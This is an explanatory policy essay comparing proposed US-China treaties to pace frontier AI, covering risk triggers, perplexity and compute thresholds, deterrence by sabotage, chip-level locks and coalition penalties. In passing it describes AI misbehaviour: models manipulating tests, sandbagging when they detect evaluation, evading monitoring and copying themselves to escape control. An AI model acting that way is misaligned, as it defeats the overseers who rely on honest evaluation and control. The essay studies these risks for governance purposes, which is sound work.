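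When scientists disagree about a risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. The choice of estimate could decide whether AI exceeds a risk limit like the one for nuclear plants, which they say must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. The worried specialists in the adversarial collaboration put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20% by 2100, or about 0.3% a year, which is 30 times the reactor limit. The sceptics put it at 0.12% by 2100, which is about a sixth of the limit when converted to a yearly risk. These estimates cover all AI, while the limit applies to a single reactor, but an existential catastrophe would also be far worse than a damaged reactor.

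Framework conventions have a mixed record. Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed on the Montreal Protocol only two years later. They signed the climate convention in 1992, but did not agree on the Kyoto Protocol until 1997, and it took effect only in 2005. An AI convention would restrain nobody until it had a safety protocol. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by the legal researchers José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas that an AI convention should list its likely protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them.

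Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a narrower pact. Shlomit Wagman is a Harvard fellow who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering. She doubts that Washington and Beijing will soon agree on surveillance, censorship or the values AI should serve, but neither gains from losing control of it. They could therefore agree in advance on warning signs, such as:

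- AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself.
- Models become more skilful at manipulating the tests that people give them.
- Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities.
- A developer's use of computation rises unusually fast.
- Developers adopt methods that make it much harder for people to see what their systems are doing.

If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, the parties would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Wagman wants them to do this before the ability arrives, because a model that can already copy itself or evade control may be too hard to stop. Negotiators would have to express each sign as a number, because "rapidly growing" could mean very different things to a leading company and to one trying to catch up.

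### Why a sceptic might sign

Governments that disagree about the danger may find it easier to agree on a limit that applies only if a specified trigger is met. A government that thinks AI is safe does not expect the limit to take effect, so it expects to give up little by agreeing. A worried government expects to give up more, but it also expects to need the protection.

Suppose that a 20-year halt would cost a country 20% of one year's output and that a catastrophe would cost it 20 years' output. By the break-even rule, the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least one percentage point. Suppose also that the trigger has an 80% chance of being met if AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe and a 5% chance if it would not.

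| | Sceptical government | Worried government |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimate of the chance of catastrophe | 1% | 30% |
| Chance that the trigger is met | 6% | 28% |
| Cost of an immediate halt, in one year's output | 20% | 20% |
| Expected cost of a conditional halt | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Its estimate of the danger once the trigger is met | 14% | 87% |

For the sceptical government, an immediate halt would have to remove all of the danger for its benefits to match its drawbacks. Once the trigger had been met, a halt would be worthwhile if it removed a fourteenth of the danger. The government could therefore reject a halt now and sincerely promise to halt if the trigger is met. Signing early would also bind its rival, which might otherwise keep racing after that point.

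The worried government would still prefer an immediate halt, because the trigger misses a fifth of real dangers. By the government's own estimate, that leaves a 6% chance of catastrophe without warning. But if an immediate halt is unavailable, the government is much better off with the conditional limit than with no limit.

The two governments would then argue over how sensitive to make the trigger, because one that the sceptic accepts gladly may offer little protection. False alarms account for about 86% of the cost that the sceptic expects. If requiring stronger evidence cut false alarms from 5% to 1% but also cut the detection of real dangers from 80% to 40%, the sceptic's expected cost would fall to 0.3% of a year's output, while the worried government's chance of an unannounced catastrophe would triple to 18%.

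The sceptic would also face some burdens from the start, because tests, inspections and access to company secrets have to be in place before anyone can tell whether a trigger has been met.

### Disputes, evasion and delay

A government that signed a treaty because it never expected the limits to take effect has a strong reason to deny that the conditions for them have been met. Anthropic set a small example when it abandoned its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short, though a treaty, unlike that promise, would also bind competitors.

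How often a limit applies depends on how many parties must agree that its trigger has been met. Suppose the United States and China would each recognise a real danger 70% of the time and raise a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no danger, independently of each other. If both had to agree, they would act on 49% of real dangers and in only 0.25% of cases with no danger. If either could impose the limit alone, those figures would rise to 91% and nearly 10%. Either country could also impose the limit just to slow its rival.

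The immediate halt that Scher and colleagues propose would keep training forbidden until the United States and China agreed to end it, whereas a limit that depends on a trigger would let training continue until they agreed that the trigger had been met. So far, they have not even agreed on who decides whether an AI incident is serious enough to report.

An agreed trigger would at least give both sides a known line, and having one made cooperation much easier in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. But in those experiments, crossing the line automatically caused disaster. Diplomats would have to guess where the danger begins, so a government might cross the line they chose and find that nothing happened.

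Developers could also evade a trigger without openly breaking the agreement. A company could stop just below a threshold or divide its work into several smaller runs. A capable model might detect a test and perform below its ability. Monitoring several signs makes evasion harder but gives governments more to disagree about.

Scher and colleagues object to waiting mainly because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Tests may therefore reveal a dangerous ability only after the model exists. Governments would then have to control the model's use as well as further training, which would require more intrusive inspections. While governments waited, chips would spread and states might build secret data centres, making a later halt harder to verify.

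A limit triggered by released products would take effect even later. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newly published data include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. Tests would therefore have to cover internal models, as Scholefield and colleagues intend.

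### A limit on how well models predict

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of conditional limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their two principles are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive level (quoted in Downes 2026, a commentary with the same title).

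A week earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested measuring those levels by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its perplexity is lower if it gave the correct piece a higher probability. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss. On the usual scale, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct piece a probability of about 37% on average, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%.

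Pachocki puts the loss of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, but he accepts this because he considers shared safety measures urgent.

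Perplexity has an advantage over counting computation because a company that trains more efficiently gets a lower loss from the same number of operations. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes a commentator from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is much better than computation alone for this reason.

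The same data suggest that a warning line that seemed early enough in 2025 could now leave governments too little time to confirm a result and respond. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken about two years and nine months at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

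Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes the losses of Anthropic's models, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. He is judging a competitor's proposal, though much of his evidence concerns OpenAI's own models.

His first objection is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for doing tasks well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports his comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the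 more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. Unlike on most tests, a developer would want its model to look worse on this one. It could change its training to raise the loss without reducing the model's useful abilities, at almost no cost.

Finally, a limit on loss might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the time below the limit finding better ways to train, then advance rapidly once the limit rose (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

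Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. According to 凤凰网科技, he considers these measures compatible with the waiting period Amodei has proposed for new models. Pachocki had also allowed for measurements besides loss, so the two scientists disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan's examples are a strong argument against using loss alone.

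Neither proposal settles who would judge whether the safeguards are good enough. If someone independent can refuse to raise a limit, Downes is too harsh in calling OpenAI's plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But the plan is hard to distinguish from the Seoul commitments if each company decides for itself. OpenAI also still says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

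A model's loss depends on the text used to test it, and OpenAI tested on its own computer code. If Washington and Beijing adopted the measure, they would also need a test set that neither rival had written alone and that developers could not see in advance. They might be able to run such a test with confidential computing.

### How compute thresholds age

Most proposed treaties still rely on compute thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A fixed threshold loosens faster when training efficiency improves faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to their limit of 10²⁴ operations.

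| Years after signing | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ model from year 0 | Year-0 equivalent of a new 10²⁴ model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

If nobody lowered the limit, after five years it would allow models as capable as those that once needed 243 times the permitted computation. If governments lowered it to keep models' abilities constant, it would eventually apply to very small groups of chips. By the fifth year, sixteen H100s could complete a forbidden training run in about three days. After that, ordinary consumer computers might become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

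Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery could make a threshold obsolete before officials meet to discuss it.

Some thresholds are already out of date. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 used the same figure. 机器之心 reports that in December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this, often far less. Some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier, so a rule meant to cover the most powerful systems would have missed several of them.

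Regular reviews would help the threshold keep pace with better training methods. Miotti and Wasil suggest that governments meet at least once a year to revise it, while other researchers recommend meeting every couple of months. At the average rate of progress, a threshold becomes three times too high in a year and about 20% too high in two months. But under Scher and colleagues' draft, either superpower could veto a lower threshold. A veto would therefore loosen the limit in practice, unless the research ban had also stopped training methods from improving.

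A threshold that counted only pretraining would miss much of the progress, as the difference between GPT-4o and o3 shows. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting reinforcement learning as training too, but inspectors then have to follow a model for longer.

### The designs side by side

Governments could combine these designs. For example, they could cap the largest training runs immediately and tighten the cap if warning signs appear. The table shows how each design would work alone.

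| Design | What it limits | When the limit starts | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' halt | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | When the agreement takes effect | The United States and China, by consensus | Both accept that development can proceed safely, perhaps after decades |
| Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty | Models above a compute threshold that fail an audit | When auditors find an unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | The institutes accept that the risk has fallen |
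| Wagman's pact | Specified development steps | When warning signs outpace safeguards | The parties, through signs agreed in advance | Safeguards catch up |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues' framework convention | AI in proportion to its risk, up to a ban | When a safety protocol takes effect | A political council with scientific advice | Better safeguards move the AI to a lower tier |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | How capable models become, with perplexity as one measure | At each agreed level of ability | Companies that adopt the limits | The developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards, and the next level applies |

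## What would make keeping the agreement pay?

None of these designs would last long if the United States or China expected to gain by breaking the agreement. Rewards and penalties can change that expectation. In the yearly game, each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5. Suppose a country that cheated also lost 2 points in every later year, or a country received an extra 2 points every year until it cheated. The table shows how much weight a country would then have to give to next year's points to keep its word.

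| Chance that cheating wins for good | No reward or penalty | Penalty of 2 | Reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One-quarter | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| One-half | No weight is enough | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Three-quarters | No weight is enough | No weight is enough | 0.67 |

A penalty and a reward of the same size deter cheating equally well if a cheater cannot win permanently. If a cheater can, the reward works better, because the winner can ignore the penalty but still loses the reward. That advantage disappears if the winner is strong enough to seize what the reward provided. Rewards also cost more than threats, because someone has to pay for them every year the agreement survives, while a threat that works costs little.

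### Throttling China's trade

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling, or restricting trade, to bring about a mutual deal. The obvious target is computing power, both chips and rented time in data centres.

The yearly game suggests why the plan needs both a threat and fair terms. A freeze that kept China in second place would hold only if China gave next year a weight of at least 0.75. If China also lost 1 point a year to throttling after it cheated, the minimum would fall to 0.6. Under an equal deal, the minimum would be 0.5 without the threat of throttling and 0.4 with it. On these figures, equal terms do more than throttling to keep China in the agreement. The threat may matter more before anyone signs,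 because it makes having no deal worse for China.

The threat is believable only if the United States can slow China down. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. One lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. The other enforces strict controls on chips, smuggling and remote access.

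| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent computing power to China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese factories do well, strict controls will make much less difference in 2030 than in 2027. A Chinese government that expects this could refuse a deal and wait, as in Fearon's war of attrition.

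Beijing must also believe that the pressure would stop if it agreed. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit without tying them to any AI limit. If Washington would restrict trade anyway, China gains nothing by complying. Washington has also enforced its controls unevenly. Rhodium Group reports that the US Commerce Department delayed for months before blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

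China can retaliate. It answered earlier American controls by limiting exports of critical minerals (Liu and Lee, 2026, *Strategic Stalemates*), and chip makers depend on some of these minerals. Rhodium Group expects fear of such retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to either policy.

Critics of throttling exports mainly object that it drives China to build what it can no longer buy. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's AI effort by deepening the dependence that motivates it. An expert comment republished by Wired-Gov, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), adds that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. The Cold War record supports the critics. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), CoCom, the group through which Western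 countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, kept expanding its controls. This weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway.

Supporters can reply that throttling only has to make delay a disadvantage while negotiations last. Whether they are right depends on how fast AI advances. Anthropic and many American hawks think AI could be building its own successors within months, and that the first country to reach that point might gain a decisive lead. In that case, better Chinese chip factories in 2032 would matter little. If AI's effects arrive gradually, the United States could use up its leverage early and later face a self-sufficient rival.

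A threat may also confirm Chinese officials' suspicion that the US wants to contain China. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who think Americans on both sides of the pacing debate have this aim. Goldstein and Salib's insistence on a mutual deal partly answers this suspicion, but only if Washington offers terms that China can recognise as mutual.

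### Sharing the benefits

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, relies heavily on rewards. It describes a future in which the United States and China stop AI from rapidly improving itself, publish their frontier research, and let other companies and countries catch up. Superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, argues that China might accept because its leaders share some American fears about the speed of AI, and because they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

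An agreement that enforces parity is much less attractive to the side that is ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions likely to win over Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington refuse.

Supporters of Plan A reply that there would be enough new wealth to satisfy everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, expects the economy to grow extremely fast even under the slowdown, perhaps doubling every year. Both countries would be richer, but one could still become much stronger than the other. Astral Codex Ten notes that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Plan A therefore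 needs joint limits on growth as well as on AI.

Some rewards make cheating easier. A country that receives advanced chips, for example, can use them to train a forbidden model. Access to a finished model over the internet is safer, because the supplier can cut it off at once and the user never holds the weights. But China would then depend on an American company, which is the position it wants to escape.

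Joint ownership would avoid that dependence. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that both governments back a single leading laboratory. Neither would then fall behind the other by holding back its own companies. But each would learn a great deal from the shared work, and could leave with that knowledge if it thought it could finish alone.

Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to Plan A, raises the same worry about China in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, China would gain the published algorithms and nearly match American computing power. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is now. A reward that raises a country's chance of winning can therefore also make cheating more attractive, which offsets part of the reward's deterrent effect.

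Governments could also offer security. American protection helped persuade West Germany and Japan to do without nuclear weapons. But Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. An assurance is least reliable when it comes from the most likely attacker, which is how the United States and China regard each other. Each would probably find the other's promise of restraint more convincing if it kept enough AI of its own to defend itself.

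### Threatening to sabotage the project

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If any state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

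The threat of sabotage removes much of the reward for racing. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 4 if it races while its rival is careful and 3 if both hold back. If a sabotaged project is worth nothing, racing against a careful rival has a lower expected payoff than holding back once sabotage has more than a one-in-four chance of success. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat is believable because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage and a state that expects a rival to dominate it has every reason to act. They argue that this kind of mutual deterrence, which they call MAIM, already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence has an advantage over racing because it slows both countries, whereas a country that races to slow its rival also speeds up its own dangerous work.

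They also explain how the arrangement could become unstable. Better cyber defences and AI-assisted surveillance may make covert sabotage impossible. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, and any strike could start a war between nuclear powers.

Fear of war also might not restrain a government that was about to lose. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails in a winner-takes-all race because governments may consider the loss of sovereignty worse than mutual destruction. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines when states might go to war to win such a race or to stop a rival from winning it. MAIM depends on states being tempted enough to attack that their threats are credible, but never so tempted that they attack a harmless project.

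The difficulty is judging when a project has become dangerous. Suppose a government thinks domination by its rival would be seven times as bad as the conflict a strike would start. It would then strike if it saw at least a one-in-seven (14%) chance that the rival was trying to break out. In the earlier example of an imperfect test, an alarm was right 16% of the time. An alarm would therefore be enough to justify a strike, but about five out of six strikes would hit a country that was keeping its word.

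A government can reduce the harm from such mistakes by starting with a milder attack, such as corrupting a training run, then asking for an explanation and waiting. Building data centres far from cities would also reduce deaths if the government later bombed them. But mild attacks are easier to justify on weak evidence, so governments would carry out more of them. If these attacks kept ruining a country's legal research, it might reasonably decide that the agreement gave it no protection.

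### Holding each other's data centres hostage

Plan A tries to make sabotage part of the agreement by having each country give the other a way to destroy the data centres it builds after signing. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Chips in the United States would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and chips in China would need codes from the United States. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could put its new data centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that other countries could host the data centres if Mongolia and Canada refused.

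The scheme responds to a danger that the slowdown itself creates. Plan A pauses software progress while the world keeps building chips. Forethought uses the project's estimates that computing power will grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. On those estimates, if the deal broke down in 2033, runaway progress would be about 25 times faster than if the deal had never existed. By 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, and a year's worth of change could take less than a day. Destroying the new data centres would return both countries to roughly where they started.

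A cheat would have to act before its rival could respond. Kokotajlo expects violations to be discovered quickly because companies would publish the logs of their research data centres in real time. With monthly audits, a cheat could have up to a month before the next inspection. Forethought reply that even a few days could be too long, since a cheat might finish its work or copy its model elsewhere before losing its chips.

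Forethought worry most about whether a country would carry out its threat to punish cheating. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here discourage the punishment. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race.

Carrying out its threat of destruction might even reduce China's chance of winning. In Plan A, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. Each country also keeps its pre-deal share of chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, and in storage China has only a tenth as much computing power as the United States. If China carried out its threat, it would fall back to that one-tenth, while the United States would keep whatever its secret project had learned. To prevent a quick recovery, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories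 and AI-run industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

Plan A's own forecasters put the chance that governments adopt it or something similar at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they do. Forethought would start with the opposite arrangement, in which countries stop adding chips and allow software to improve slowly. That leaves less unused computing power for a cheat to exploit, so the agreement depends less on a threat that perhaps nobody would want to carry out. But secret projects could obtain better software through leaks much more easily than they could obtain a data centre.

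### Chips that apply the rules themselves

Inspectors can report a violation, but someone else then has to stop it. A chip with the agreed rules built in could block the forbidden work itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, describes AI chips that each carry a second, secure processor. This processor can certify what the chip has done or enforce a set of rules that governments update together.

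Proponents expect agreements that use such chips to be more stable, partly because a cheater would have to break or replace thousands of devices before it could begin. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, a secret programme with a 10% monthly chance of success required a 56% monthly chance of detection. If locked chips cut the chance of success to 2%, a 10% monthly chance of detection would be enough. The chips also make the penalty easier to impose. If they need regular permission to keep running, a government can stop a cheater by not renewing it, whereas under MAIM it would have to order an attack.

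Either country could also use the same feature to coerce the other. During a dispute over Taiwan, for example, it might withhold permission and shut down its rival's hospitals and banks along with its research. Aarne and Petrie consider ways to limit such abuse, including updates that need the approvers' consensus and a basic set of rules for the chips to fall back on. A fallback that keeps ordinary services running would make blackmail less effective, but the more a chip can do without permission, the weaker the penalty for cheating.

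Aarne and Petrie suggest guarding against back doors in the design by giving each chip two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. A back door in one would be useless unless the other had it too. They think this might raise the added cost from around 5% to 10%, which they consider bearable.

Inspectors would also need to watch factories. If they took apart one in every thousand finished devices at random, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance if there were just one. Random checks are therefore useful against a secret training project, which needs many tampered devices. They are less useful against a thief, who may need only one to copy a powerful model out of the system. Chips already in use would need separate treatment until they wore out or their owners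 replaced them.

### Why agreements tend to be small or shallow

An agreement between two countries can lose its value if other countries keep racing. The economist Scott Barrett showed in the 1990s why it is hard to get every country to join an agreement that no authority can enforce. In another example with ten equal countries, each country's limits lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which is worth 0.2% of a year's output to every country. This time the limits cost only 0.5% of output.

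Two countries acting together would each gain 0.4%, less than the 0.5% each would pay. With three, each would gain 0.6%, slightly more than it would pay. If one of the three left, the other two would abandon the agreement, so all three have a reason to stay. A fourth member would do better to leave, because it would save 0.5% and lose only 0.2% while the other three carried on. The table repeats the calculation for higher costs.

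| Cost to each country | Countries in a stable agreement | Net gain to each member | Net gain to each country if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 1.1% | 6 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1.9% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All ten take part only when cooperation gains them almost nothing. When it would gain them a lot, most stay out and benefit from the efforts of a few. Negotiators can attract more members by asking less of each, but this makes the agreement shallow. Downs and colleagues suspected that most treaties were shallow.

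Loss of control over AI fits this model imperfectly. The table assumes that each country's restraint adds a little safety, but one country that builds an uncontrollable system could cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Suppose restraint were worth 2% of output to each country when all ten held back, and nothing otherwise. A country that left would then save 0.5% and lose 2%, so full membership would be stable. Having no agreement would also be stable, because no country would hold back alone. In this situation, known as a trust dilemma, one government that doubted the danger could prevent the whole group from moving to full membership.

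### Clubs with a price for staying out

A club tries to solve Barrett's problem by penalizing countries that stay out. In the first row of the table, a country that leaves an agreement that all ten countries have joined gains 0.3% of its output, so any larger penalty would keep it in. In 2015 William Nordhaus applied this idea to climate change and found that without penalties, only groups making minimal emissions cuts were stable, but small tariffs on imports from outsiders could hold together a large group making deep cuts. The Montreal Protocol used the threat of trade sanctions in a similar way.

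A club is weakest at the start, when it has few members to impose the penalty. Suppose each member's trade barriers cost an outsider 0.05% of output. With three members, an outsider would lose only 0.15% and would stay out. With seven, it would lose 0.35%, and joining would pay. The United States and China together account for about two-fifths of world output, so staying out of a club they founded could be costly from the first day. But tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them, and no outsider is strong enough to punish the two founders, so the founders would have to hold each other to the agreement by other means.

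MIRI, where Scher and colleagues drafted their proposed halt, recommends this kind of core. Countries that joined could use the members' computing clusters for beneficial work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The ban would also protect companies that obey the rules from rivals that save money by ignoring them. Plan A would offer other countries data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but only a limited say in decisions.

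Countries outside an agreement can weaken it without building superintelligence. MIRI worry that companies would move banned research abroad, that scientists would follow, and that better algorithms developed there would reduce the need for chips. MIRI therefore propose that member countries forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, and pay former AI developers to move into safer work. Anyone who went abroad to continue the research could face arrest. Governments might find these rules hard to reconcile with academic freedom, and a researcher in a country that refused to extradite would have little to fear.

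MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that pursue forbidden weapons. These precedents are discouraging, since North Korea built its bomb despite severe sanctions. MIRI's better argument is that outsiders to a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies couldn't make state-of-the-art AI chips, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. This restriction would last longest if research outside the coalition advanced slowly.

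A third AI power would complicate an agreement between the United States and China. Forethought points out that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout without China's help, and would have to worry that Europe and China might cheat together.

### Punishing a violation that may end in disaster

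An ordinary sanction comes after the offence and can last for years, which is too late if the offence has already caused a catastrophe or made one party the permanent winner. A useful penalty has to stop the project before it is finished, and the punisher has to prefer imposing it to ignoring the offence.

The break-even rule gives a rough idea of when keeping the agreement would be worthwhile. The table assumes a catastrophe that would cost 20 years' output, and its figures for the punisher's costs are illustrative.

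| Penalty | Cost to the punisher, in one year's output | Cut in the chance of catastrophe that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold permission from the cheat's chips | 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Cut off trade in AI goods and services | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Destroy both sides' new data centres | 20% | 1 in 100 |
| Destroy most AI-run industry on both sides | 100% | 1 in 20 |

A government that accepted the sceptics' estimate of a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 might still respond to a violation by withholding permission or stopping trade. But it would not destroy its own data centres unless the violation convinced it that the danger was far greater. A cheat that knew this could ignore the larger threats. Even if the government that signed the agreement was worried enough to carry them out, its successor may not be.

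Small penalties are more believable but may be too slow. A trade ban would do little to stop a project that needs only two more weeks. Withholding permission works quickly, but only if the cheat has not already disabled the locks. Governments could start with small penalties at the first unexplained sign and impose harsher ones if the work continues. The early penalties would also show whether governments were willing to act.

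Forethought suggests that governments could make even the harshest threat credible by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval, so that no president could hesitate. But if such a system had even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have about a 10% chance of attacking an innocent country within a decade. Governments would also have to trust AI with the decision to attack, even though they had made the agreement because they did not yet trust AI.
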